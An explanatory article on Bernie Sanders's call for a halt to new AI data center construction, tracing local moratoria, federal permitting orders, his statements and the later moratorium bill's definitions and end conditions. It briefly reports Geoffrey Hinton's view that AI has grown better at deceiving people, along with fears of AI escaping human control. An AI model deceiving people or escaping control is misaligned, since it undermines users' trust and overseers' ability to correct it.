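# Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new AI data centers

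## What are AI data centers, and why were they contested by late 2025?

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models at scale. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called for a national moratorium on building new ones, meaning a legal halt until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Technology companies were already building data centers across the United States with President Donald Trump's support, while residents, some local governments and a coalition of mostly environmental groups were trying to slow or stop them.

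### What the buildings do and consume

Data centers long predate the AI boom. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, defines a data center as a facility for computer systems and related storage and telecommunications equipment. An AI data center differs mainly in its chips. Its servers have ordinary processors as well as accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once.

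Those chips are used for training and inference. In training, a model learns from very large datasets while the computers run at close to full load. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and it rises and falls with user demand. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at about 80 percent of their computing capability on average, and that inference servers will run at only about 20 percent in 2030. A company with many users therefore needs far more machines than its average traffic would suggest, and an idle AI server still draws about a fifth of its rated power.

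Companies also build large data centers because more computing capacity on one site makes it easier to train more capable AI models. The computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The group's database, *AI data centers*, compares the power use of such sites to that of small cities and shows that the largest go from bare land to operation in under two years. In November 2026 the largest in operation, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts (a megawatt is one million watts) for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

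Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which operators remove with air or water. Quartz (2026) reports Google's estimate that cooling with water instead of air cuts a data center's energy use by roughly 10 percent. A town that bars a developer from using water for cooling may therefore get a data center that uses more electricity.

How much water this takes depends heavily on what is counted. Google's data centers worldwide consumed 4.3 billion gallons in 2021, Trellis reported, or about 450,000 gallons a day for an average site. That figure covers all the work the data centers did, including search and email as well as AI, but not the water that power plants consumed in generating their electricity. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) gives a total of 10.9 billion gallons for 2025, up 34 percent in a year, but that covers the whole company and doesn't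 isolate AI either. Google counts against this the water it pays to restore to rivers and aquifers, which Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts at 7.7 billion gallons, or about 78 percent of its freshwater consumption. Google also argues that all US data centers use less than 1 percent of the water Americans put on their lawns. That may well be right nationally, but it does little to answer concerns in dry places such as Arizona, where Quartz notes that water utilities in Phoenix and two other cities have capped industrial use.

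### The building boom in late 2025

The count in circulation when Sanders spoke was from Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* (2025), published on December 18, which listed more than 4,000 data centers operating in the United States and nearly 3,000 under construction or planned. The numbers cover data centers of every kind and came from two groups friendly to the industry, the American Edge Project and the Technology Councils of North America. Other lists are shorter. Axios gives Virginia, the leading state, 663 operating and 595 on the way, while Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*, which uses a commercial directory as of February 2026, gives it 398 and 287. The gap is too wide for timing to explain, so the two lists presumably differ in what they count as one data center.

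The number of data centers is a poor measure of AI computing capacity because a few sites hold a large share of the equipment. Epoch AI estimated that 13 large US data centers had about 15 percent of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025.

Electricity is a better measure. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US consumption. This again includes ordinary data centers but not cryptocurrency mining. When Sanders made his call, the laboratory's forecast was 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028 (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2024). The 2026 update has a central estimate of 11.8 percent by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3. AI accounts for much of the growth. In 2024, 4.2 million of 30.9 million servers had accelerators, and the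 central case has nearly 19 million AI servers by 2030. These forecasts depend on expected chip sales, which analysts often revise. Recent estimates of unit shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half while revenue estimates rose, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips.

Data center construction was also moving into the countryside, where land is cheaper. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67 percent of planned data centers were in rural areas, compared with 13 percent of those already operating.

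Meta's Hyperion project is among the largest AI data centers. The company broke ground in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024. A year later, Meta's *One Year In* (2025) said the site would house the company's largest cluster of computers for AI training and reported more than $875 million in contracts with Louisiana businesses. The original design called for 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) on 2,250 acres. A photograph in Goldman's *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (2026) shows Trump at the White House in August 2025, holding up a graphic that set the data center against a map of Manhattan. Meta has since bought about 1,400 more acres, and in July 2026 it raised the planned capacity to 5 gigawatts and the cost from $27 billion to more than $50 billion, Quartz (2026) reported.

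### Local halts and the fight over Saline Township

On August 22, 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, voted unanimously to stop accepting data center applications for a year. All ten members had sponsored the measure, according to KCUR (2025). Residents had objected to Project Cumulus, a proposal of about $1 billion, because of its secrecy and the risk of water contamination. The developer had already withdrawn it before the vote. St. Louis Magazine's *St. Charles data center fight draws St. Louis’ attention* called St. Charles the first US city to ban data centers.

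Other local governments had already paused data centers. *Missouri Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of such measures, lists a 100-day pause in the city of Peculiar in August 2024. In Georgia, Douglas County adopted a 90-day pause in March 2025 and Coweta County adopted a 180-day pause in May, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *$17B Data Center Proposal in Coweta County is Latest to Prompt Moratorium* (2025). The AI Now Institute notes that Prince George's County, Maryland, followed with a six-month pause in September. Most of these pauses were meant to allow time to rewrite zoning rules that had not been written with data centers in mind. The St. Charles city code, for example, treated them as warehouses.

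*Moratorium Nation*, a legal survey (Bommarito, 2026), finds that Pennsylvania and Virginia do not allow local moratoria. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it had no power to impose a blanket halt and instead required each project to seek special approval.

On September 10, 2025, the board of Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of about 2,200 people, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center. Two days later the developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued for "exclusionary zoning". Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that laws against this practice were first meant to stop towns from using zoning to keep out poorer or minority residents, but in Michigan they can also apply to a township that has an industrial zoning category with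 no land assigned to it, as Saline Township did. The township's lawyers warned that the landowners would add a claim for damages, and in October the board voted 4–1 to settle. The township supervisor, James Marion, who cast the only vote against settling, said afterwards, "I think the data center pushed us too fast."

The township received concessions in return for signing. According to Planet Detroit (2025), Related Digital agreed to build on only 250 acres, keep noise to 55 decibels, use no water for cooling and pay $14 million toward fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. The company also promised tax revenue of at least $1.6 million a year for the township and $8 million for local schools. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the deal "the lesser of two evils". Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed* makes a broader case for the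 project, citing more than 2,500 construction jobs, hundreds of permanent ones and, by the developer's estimate, four times the township's previous property tax revenue.

Opposition continued after the settlement. On December 1, dozens of people protested in the nearby city of Saline, chanting "No secret deals", and by then they knew the 1.4-gigawatt data center would serve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the software company Oracle, according to Michigan Public's *Saline residents protest data center project, chant "no secret deals"* (2025). That month Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked a court to undo the settlement, arguing that the board had not voted in public. Township officials told Planet Detroit (2025) that the vote was public and a clerical error made it look otherwise. Planet Detroit reported that a judge later denied her motion.

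By April 2026, major construction was under way. The finished site should draw power equal to about a quarter of the current peak capacity of DTE, the local utility. DTE denies that other customers will pay more, but Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, told regulators and the public that the power contracts were too heavily redacted to prove DTE's claim (Michigan Public, *Saline Township data center*, 2026).

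### The Trump administration's push to build

The federal government, by contrast, wanted to speed up construction. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*, the administration blamed environmental permits and other rules for making digital infrastructure almost impossible to build. A July 23 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), aimed to remove these obstacles for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the power lines, turbines and chips they depend on. It directed agencies to offer loans, grants and tax incentives, open federal land to developers and find ways to exempt projects from full environmental review.

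On December 11, 2025, Trump signed a second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this one against state AI laws. It argues that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies in a race with foreign adversaries. The order creates a Justice Department task force to sue states, tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them, and asks two White House advisers to draft a federal bill that would preempt, or override, state laws. The order does not itself strike down any law.

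The order bars the draft bill from proposing to preempt state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. The bill, the order's main challenge to state laws, would therefore not target state restrictions on data center construction, but the order does not repeat this exception for the task force's lawsuits.

### Calls for a national halt

Three days before that order, on December 8, more than 230 organizations sent Congress a letter asking for a national moratorium on the approval and construction of all new data centers, not only those for AI, until "adequate regulations" were in place. The letter does not specify what those regulations would contain. The environmental group Food & Water Watch organized the letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), and the signers included Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, Physicians for Social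 Responsibility and many state and local groups.

The letter gives five reasons. If the number of data centers triples in five years, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and, for cooling alone, as much water as 18.5 million households. Fossil fuels supply 56 percent of their power. Electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, an increase the signatories attribute largely to data centers. The letter also cites an unnamed AI executive's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

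These claims differ in strength. The tripling is an assumption, but a plausible one, because in the later Berkeley Lab forecast data centers' electricity use more than triples between 2024 and 2030. The rise in rates is documented, but its cause is disputed. The jobs figure is one person's prediction. In June 2026 a second letter, with more than 520 signatories, narrowed the demand to "hyperscale" (very large) data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

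Others had already proposed pausing AI itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of human control over machines that nobody fully understood, but did not mention electricity or water.

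More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the laboratories carried on with their work. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom" and had not felt able to stop. The letter called for oversight of "large pools of computational capability" but left companies free to keep building them.

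## What did Sanders call for, and when?

Sanders first called for a national moratorium in a four-minute video posted on X on December 16, 2025, eight days after Food & Water Watch and its allies sent Congress their letter. He said he would push to halt construction of the data centers that power AI. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, wrote that Sanders was "likely" the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium. In March 2026, The Guardian called him the first lawmaker to back the groups' demand, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

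People sometimes date the call later than it was made, because many heard of it only through a CNN interview on December 28 or articles in January. Sanders had spent months working on AI and jobs before he first mentioned stopping construction, and most of the reasons he gave in December came from that earlier work.

### What he had said about AI before

In 2023 Sanders argued that workers who use AI should get a four-day week, according to The Spectator Australia's *Inside the Democrats’ AI skepticism* (2026). In October 2025 he proposed a "robot tax" on corporations that use AI and released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. His office repeated that figure in November in *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He was also investigating AI as ranking member (the senior minority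 member) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The committee's subjects probably explain some of his emphasis. His early proposals were about who would share in the gains from AI and did not limit how many computers anyone could build.

On November 18, Sanders interviewed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at a Georgetown University event titled "AI: The Promise and the Peril". Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for foundational work in machine learning and has warned about AI since leaving Google in 2023. The two discussed mass unemployment, people who turn to chatbots for company, and robot armies. Hinton thought robot armies would weaken an incentive to keep the peace, because a country could go to war without losing soldiers.

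Sanders said AI could personalize education, widen access to health care and help the move to cleaner energy, but he doubted that it would do so while people such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos were funding it. "They are not staying up at night worrying about working people," he said, as quoted in The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025). For him the struggle was over "who controls it and who benefits from it". He later repeated the line about working people in the video and on CNN.

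The student magazine's account of the evening does not mention data centers. Hinton told the audience that universities should not try to keep AI out, "because that's the future". The Hoya's *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy* reported that he and Sanders urged caution and regulation while treating AI as inevitable.

On December 2, Sanders published an opinion piece in The Guardian, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, listing the questions that he and his staff planned to answer in a coming report. They included who should be in charge of the changes AI brings, what would happen to privacy, and whether robot soldiers would make governments more willing to go to war. He broke down the October estimate of job losses by occupation, writing that AI and automation could replace 40 percent of registered nurses, 64 percent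 of accountants and 89 percent of fast-food workers. He also cited a Common Sense Media poll in which 72 percent of US teenagers said they had used AI for companionship. He asked whether people could lose control of the planet to machines, because Hinton had told him that AI would eventually become smarter than humans.

On the question about the environment, Sanders wrote that a relatively small data center can use more electricity than 80,000 homes, and that Meta's Louisiana project would use as much as 1.2 million homes. He also described that project as the size of Manhattan, but its original 2,250 acres are less than a sixth of the island's area. He wrote that Americans in one community after another were fighting "soaring electric bills" and the loss of scarce water.

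Nearly every argument Sanders later made for a moratorium was in print by December 2, but he had not yet called for one. He promised only "a very specific set of recommendations" to Congress, in a piece that also criticized Trump's planned order against state AI laws. The groups' letter followed on December 8, and Trump signed the order on December 11. It seems likely that Sanders took the idea of a moratorium from the letter but supported it with his own reasons. Hinton is a less likely source, because when CNN asked him later that month what government should do at a minimum, he said it should make companies test their chatbots properly before release.

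### The video of December 16

Sanders began by calling AI and robotics the most transformative technologies in human history. He said "the very wealthiest people on Earth" were pushing them, and named Musk, Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Peter Thiel and Bill Gates, according to WCBM (2025), a radio station whose website transcribed much of the video. He asked viewers whether they believed these men stayed up at night worrying about working families. He did not believe so himself, and said they wanted "even more wealth, and even more power", as quoted by Wilkins in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Halt on Construction of New Data Centers*.

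Sanders turned next to jobs, citing technology leaders' own predictions. Musk had said, "AI and robots will replace all jobs. Working will be optional." Gates had said that people "won't be needed for most things". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. If anything like that happened, Sanders asked, "how will people survive if they have no income?" The strength of that question depends on how reliable the forecasts are, and all three came from men with money or a career in technology. But Sanders did not have to show that the forecasts were right, only that the people financing AI expected mass unemployment and had not said how people would support themselves.

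In the same part of the video, Sanders said of the loss of income, "Very few members of Congress are seriously thinking about this." According to a summary by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he then turned to children. He said millions of them were growing isolated from real relationships and "getting their emotional support from AI". He asked viewers whether they wanted a future in which human beings no longer interact with each other, and said he did not.

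Sanders said that the process was moving very quickly and that "we need to slow it down", because all of the people should have a part in deciding the future of AI. "For a start", he said, "I will be pushing for a moratorium" on the data centers behind what he called an "unregulated sprint to develop and deploy AI". He said a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up" and help ensure that the benefits went beyond the wealthiest people on Earth. The post that accompanied the video repeated the pledge almost word for word, but called those people "the 1%".

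On this reasoning, the moratorium would give Congress time to act. Halting construction would not by itself create jobs or pay for health care, and Sanders did not suggest that it would. It helps only if Congress uses the delay to pass laws that do, and "for a start" implies that he had further measures in mind. His third point fits the moratorium least well, because the chatbots that worried him were already running in existing data centers. A ban on new data centers would not by itself stop children from using those chatbots.

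Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction* lists three points in Sanders's video: who is pushing AI, what it will do to the working class, and the isolation of children. Davidson noticed that he did not mention the climate. In the published accounts, he also does not mention electricity bills or water, although those were the main complaints of the residents then fighting data centers. Common Dreams reported that on the same day, at a rally in Michigan against the Saline Township project, Attorney General Dana Nessel asked the crowd whether they trusted DTE, OpenAI and Oracle to look after their interests.

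Sanders's Senate office posted the four-minute address, while a separate video about the local complaints appeared on his personal X account. Its host, Simon Rosenblum-Larson, an organizer with the senator's campaign committee, Friends of Bernie Sanders, talked about rising bills, heavy water use and how few jobs data centers bring to the places where they are built. The accompanying post said two years of emissions from AI data centers were equivalent to driving more than 300 billion miles and called for a moratorium on "new AI data centers". WRE News reported the two videos together but gave no date for the one on his personal account.

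### The CNN interview of December 28

Twelve days after the first video, Jake Tapper gave a full hour of CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) to AI. Hinton appeared first and said he was "probably more worried" than two years earlier, because AI had progressed faster than he expected and become better at deceiving people. Tapper then asked Sanders what he feared most.

"Fearful of a lot, Jake," Sanders replied, and listed much the same concerns as in the video: the billionaires' motives, the predictions of Musk and Gates, and children getting emotional support from a machine. He added, in a point missing from the accounts of the video, that Hinton thought AI would soon be smarter than human beings, so the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept" as people might have thought.

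Sanders brought up the moratorium in response to a clip Tapper played of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai said that AI would bring extraordinary benefits along with "societal disruptions", change some jobs and create new opportunities, and that "people will need to adapt". Tapper remarked that Pichai spoke as if all this were simply happening. Sanders replied, "Right, while they make huge amounts of money."

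He then said that data centers were "sprouting all over the country" and raising electric bills, and that the country needed "to be thinking seriously about a moratorium" on them. He said it was not good enough for "the oligarchs" to tell everyone else to adapt, and asked whether they would guarantee health care to all and make housing free when people had no jobs. He concluded that one way to slow AI down "would probably be a moratorium on data centers."

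This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to Pichai. Pichai may be right that people can adapt, as they have to earlier technologies, but adapting costs money, and those telling others to adapt had not offered to pay for any of it. Sanders did not dispute Pichai's suggestion that new jobs would appear.

Tapper then said the chief executives would accuse him of "stifling entrepreneurship and innovation". Sanders replied that technology was not bad, but its function "must be to improve life for human beings", not to make Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos richer. He asked whether workers would get a much shorter week for the same pay if AI made them far more productive, and said the country should guarantee them health care if it put them out of work. He never said whether a moratorium would stifle innovation. Instead he talked about what innovation is for, which let him return to the four-day week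 he had wanted in 2023. Someone who thinks faster innovation is the surest way to better medicine, for example, would still want to know what would be lost during a pause.

When Tapper asked for other recommendations, Sanders proposed a vigorous study of AI's effects on mental health. If it found that the technology was creating more loneliness and illness, he said, "we have got to figure out a way to stop it". He offered no plan for getting a moratorium through Congress. He blamed the industry's money for the lack of action, citing more than $270 million that Musk had spent to help elect Trump. When asked whether a bipartisan majority would ever take significant action, he said he didn't know.

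Sanders was more tentative on CNN than he had been in the video. In the video, on December 16, he said he "will be pushing for" a moratorium. On CNN, on December 28, he described it as something to be "thinking seriously about" and "probably" one way among others to slow AI. The softer wording looks more like the looseness of live television than a retreat, since he had already committed to a moratorium and was talking about a bill within three weeks.

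Other coverage overstated the proposal. WCBM described "a wholesale moratorium on the development of artificial intelligence technology" and wrongly placed the interview on CBS's Face the Nation. Bowden's article in The Independent was headlined *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. Sanders had asked for a halt to the construction of new data centers, which would have let companies keep training new models in the ones they already had. He did want AI to slow down, but he called for a direct pause on its development only later, as a separate demand.

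### From the call to a bill

Some articles from January 2026 read as though the proposal were new. Tech Newsday's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause on new AI data centers* (2026), dated January 6, refers to "a recent post on X", but the words about "the 1 percent" come from the December 16 post. Nothing in the January coverage points to a second announcement, such as a new video with the words "hit pause". On January 19, Business Insider also dated the first call to the December video.

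*Bernie Sanders's AI data center pause isn't catching on in Congress yet* (2026), a Business Insider article reposted by News Controller, adds that Sanders had told Business Insider the week before that he planned to introduce legislation soon. "There's enormous issues for our economy and for our democracy," he said, and he felt the country was not ready for them. As the headline suggests, few of his colleagues had joined him.

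The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sanders traveled to California in February to confront technology executives. Around that time, he posted a video of experts discussing how AI could lead to human extinction and another in which he "interviewed" an AI tool about privacy.

On February 23, Denver's mayor announced a moratorium for the city. Sanders put out a statement the same day, this time without hedging. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he recalled that a few months earlier people had seen his proposal as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea" and added, "Well, not anymore." On March 25, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), again gave the aim as letting democracy "catch up".

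### Arguments about AI and arguments about buildings

Between December and February, Sanders gave two kinds of reasons for the moratorium. Some were about who controls AI, whose jobs it takes, what it does to children, and whether humans can keep control of it. Others were about the data centers themselves, which use electricity, water and land regardless of what their computers are doing. The mix of reasons changed from one occasion to the next.

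| | Op-ed, December 2 | Video, December 16 | CNN interview, December 28 | Statement, February 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a few billionaires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of human control over AI | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity bills | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Water | Yes | Not reported | No | Yes |
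| Moratorium | No | "will be pushing for" | "thinking seriously about" | "We need" |

Sanders consistently raised concerns about billionaires and jobs. He put more emphasis on the local effects of data centers as local opposition grew, and in the February statement he discussed these effects first, agreeing with local officials that data centers would affect land and water and drive up electricity costs. But he immediately added that these concerns "are not the only reasons to support a moratorium", and gave more space to the loss of tens of millions of jobs and the fear that AI could escape human control.

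The two kinds of reason call for different remedies. A company could address concerns about electricity bills by paying for its own power plants and grid connections, and in January Trump was demanding that technology firms "pay their own way". A town worried about its water could insist on air cooling. Neither step would address the fear that AI will take accountants' jobs, because a data center can run the same AI regardless of who pays for its electricity or how it is cooled. Sanders's main arguments therefore support a halt even where a data center causes no local problems.

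There was a practical reason to link AI with data centers: people can see a building the size of several warehouses more easily than they can see AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the later bill as an attempt to connect data centers, the most visible sign of AI in many communities, with the technology itself. For Sanders, this meant that people who had come to a meeting about noise or rates could become allies in a national argument about AI. It also left the proposal open to the criticism that it might restrict data centers without doing much to slow AI, because its effect on AI depends on how much of AI's progress requires new buildings in the United States.

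### What the call left open

Sanders gave no end date or minimum length for the moratorium. By comparison, the St. Charles ban was for one year, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months. *Sanders Proposes Moratorium on AI Data Centers*, published by CASSE, a group that advocates an economy without continual growth, interprets his proposal as a slowdown, not a permanent shutdown. That is a fair reading of "we need to slow it down", although a moratorium with no end date could still last a long time.

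Sanders was just as vague about which data centers the moratorium would cover. The groups' letter covered all new data centers, while Sanders spoke of the seemingly narrower group "powering" the race to develop AI. He did not say how to tell these apart from other data centers, and many companies run AI and ordinary computing on the same site. A law would need a dividing line, perhaps a limit on power or on the type of equipment, and would have to specify whether an owner could fill an existing building with AI chips. Sanders also left it unclear what would happen to projects already under way. In the video he referred to "the construction of data centers", which could include a half-finished site such as Meta's in Louisiana. The post on his personal account referred to "new AI data centers", which could be read as excluding such a site.

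Most important, he did not say what would end the halt. He wanted to give democracy time to catch up, but nobody can check whether it has, as they could check whether Congress had passed a particular law. The groups' letter was vague about "adequate regulations", but it did tie the end of its moratorium to some act of government.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress enacted legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The end of the moratorium would therefore depend on Congress, whose inattention Sanders had given as a reason for the moratorium.

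## What would the bill that followed do?

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate on March 25, 2026, as S. 4214. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI and expressly ends the moratorium. It would also require the Energy Department to publish reports on every AI data center and ban exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

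The bill Sanders introduced differs from the draft he posted, which is time-stamped 6:11 p.m. on March 24, only in the committee's name and a corrected spacing error. Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill with him in March but did not file the House companion, H.R. 9442, until June 24. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the two bills as identical. Both put Elon Musk's wealth at $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction", although they were introduced three months apart.

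That figure comes from the bill's findings, opening statements that explain its purpose but impose no requirements. Nine of their ten warnings about AI concern the technology or its owners' plans. One of the nine is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The tenth repeats the mistaken claim that Meta's Louisiana data center is the size of Manhattan, and adds that the site will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The findings don't mention water. As in his December video, Sanders justified halting construction mainly by the dangers of AI.

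### Which data centers the bill covers

The bill treats buildings, equipment and other fixed items, including server racks, as one AI data center if they meet three tests. They must stand on a single site or on sites that are adjacent or "otherwise connected". The same company, or companies under common control, must own or operate them, even if several tenants share the space. They must also meet at least one of these descriptions:

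- People use them for the "development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- They have a rated power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and their design or equipment allows either 20 kilowatts or more for a single server rack (a cabinet that holds a stack of servers) or liquid cooling of individual components.

The tests of location and control would prevent a company from avoiding the law by splitting a campus into small buildings or putting each building in a separate subsidiary. Most cases depend on the two descriptions, which can give surprising results.

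| Example | AI "at scale"? | Over 20 megawatts, with dense racks or liquid cooling? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 1,000-megawatt AI campus | Yes | Yes | Yes, under both descriptions |
| 10-megawatt AI site | Depends on the meaning of "at scale" | No | Only if its AI use is "at scale" |
| 30-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer for climate research, with no AI | No | Yes | Yes |

The 10-megawatt site shows that the first description has no minimum size. A site that answers questions for millions of chatbot users would almost certainly count, and a hospital that runs one AI model on a few servers probably would not, but the bill sets no number of chips, users or calculations at which AI use becomes "at scale". The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke overlooked the first description when it told clients, in *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), that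 the halt would apply to data centers with a power demand of 20 megawatts or more. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), correctly presents AI use and the 20-megawatt test as alternatives.

As the supercomputer shows, a data center can fit the second description without running any AI. The bill makes no exception for universities, national laboratories, the armed forces or ordinary commercial computing. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects that cloud and corporate data centers also exceed 20 megawatts and have dense racks. By her figures, AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

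She is right that the definition is wider than the bill's name, but there is a practical case for a test based on equipment. An inspector can check a building's power supply and cooling from the plans, before any software runs there. If the test were based only on use, a developer could describe a project as general cloud computing, finish it, and then use it for AI. An exemption for research machines would have removed the oddest result without creating that loophole.

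The wording about use is also weak because it covers facilities that "are used" for AI, and a half-built data center isn't being used yet. A court would probably read the phrase to include intended use, since the bill is clearly about new construction, but the developer of a 10-megawatt site could argue otherwise. That argument wouldn't work for a large campus, because the second description covers what a facility is "designed" to do. "Otherwise connected" is also unclear. It might mean a shared power line or private road, but it could also be read to include fiber-optic cable, which connects almost all data centers to one another.

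### What would have to stop

From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" extends the ban to projects already under way, a question Sanders had left open in December. Crews at unfinished sites such as Meta's in Louisiana or the one in Saline Township would have to stop work, regardless of what permits the companies held or how much they had spent. The bill offers no compensation and makes no exception for these projects, even for work to make a half-finished building safe.

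The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke advises builders to specify in their contracts who would pay the costs if a moratorium halted work, including those of idle workers, stored equipment and longer insurance coverage. Lenders might also charge more to finance a project that Congress could freeze.

The halt would also apply to existing AI data centers, although the bill's official title mentions only "new data centers". Owners could keep running them but not upgrade them. Otherwise, a company could respond to the moratorium by filling its old buildings with faster chips. But the bill does not define upgrading. Replacing every AI chip with a newer model would presumably count, because the bill's definition of a data center includes its equipment, while replacing one failed chip with an identical one presumably would not. It is less clear whether an owner could install a faster chip if the original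 model were no longer on sale.

The bill also does not clearly cover conversions. Suppose a company wants to put AI chips into a small data center that has only been used to store files. The building is not new, and because it is not an AI data center when the work begins, the work is not clearly an upgrade of one. The Energy Department or a court would have to decide whether the bill applies.

The bill would still let companies buy land, apply for permits and order chips for later use. Utilities could build power plants elsewhere to serve future data centers, although a company's own power plant on the same site might count as part of the data center. Most important, AI companies could keep training and releasing models with the computers they already had. The bill doesn't directly pause AI development, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described it as "a reasonable pause to the development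 of AI". Sanders first proposed a direct limit in September 2026, in a separate bill on superintelligence.

It is not settled whether Congress can order such a halt. States and local governments have traditionally decided what people may build and where. Davidson (2026) reports in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple* that analysts consider the extent of federal authority over data centers untested. The most likely basis for that authority is the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. According to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, lower courts have widely held that the internet is a channel and an instrument of interstate commerce, and data centers are essential to it. No court has yet ruled on whether this reasoning covers data centers. The argument for federal authority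 looks fairly strong, because a large data center typically serves customers in many states.

Developers could also sue over their losses. WilmerHale expects them to challenge state and local moratoria on many grounds. Some of these, such as the constitutional ban on state laws that impair contracts, apply only to states and would not help against an act of Congress. Developers could still claim that the federal government had taken their property without paying for it, and a company with a half-built campus would have a stronger case than one with an empty field.

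### What would end the halt

The bill sets two requirements for ending the moratorium. Congress would have to enact one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results, and one of those laws would have to terminate the moratorium expressly. The list has eight parts:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
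- Policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers.
- AI companies share the wealth they generate with the American people.
- New or upgraded AI data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills.
- They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities have the power to approve or reject them.
- They receive no government subsidy.
- They create union jobs, with locally prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that set the terms for a whole construction project.

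The last five rules would apply only to data centers that companies build or upgrade after the halt. The thousands already operating could go on as before, including any that had raised their neighbors' bills.

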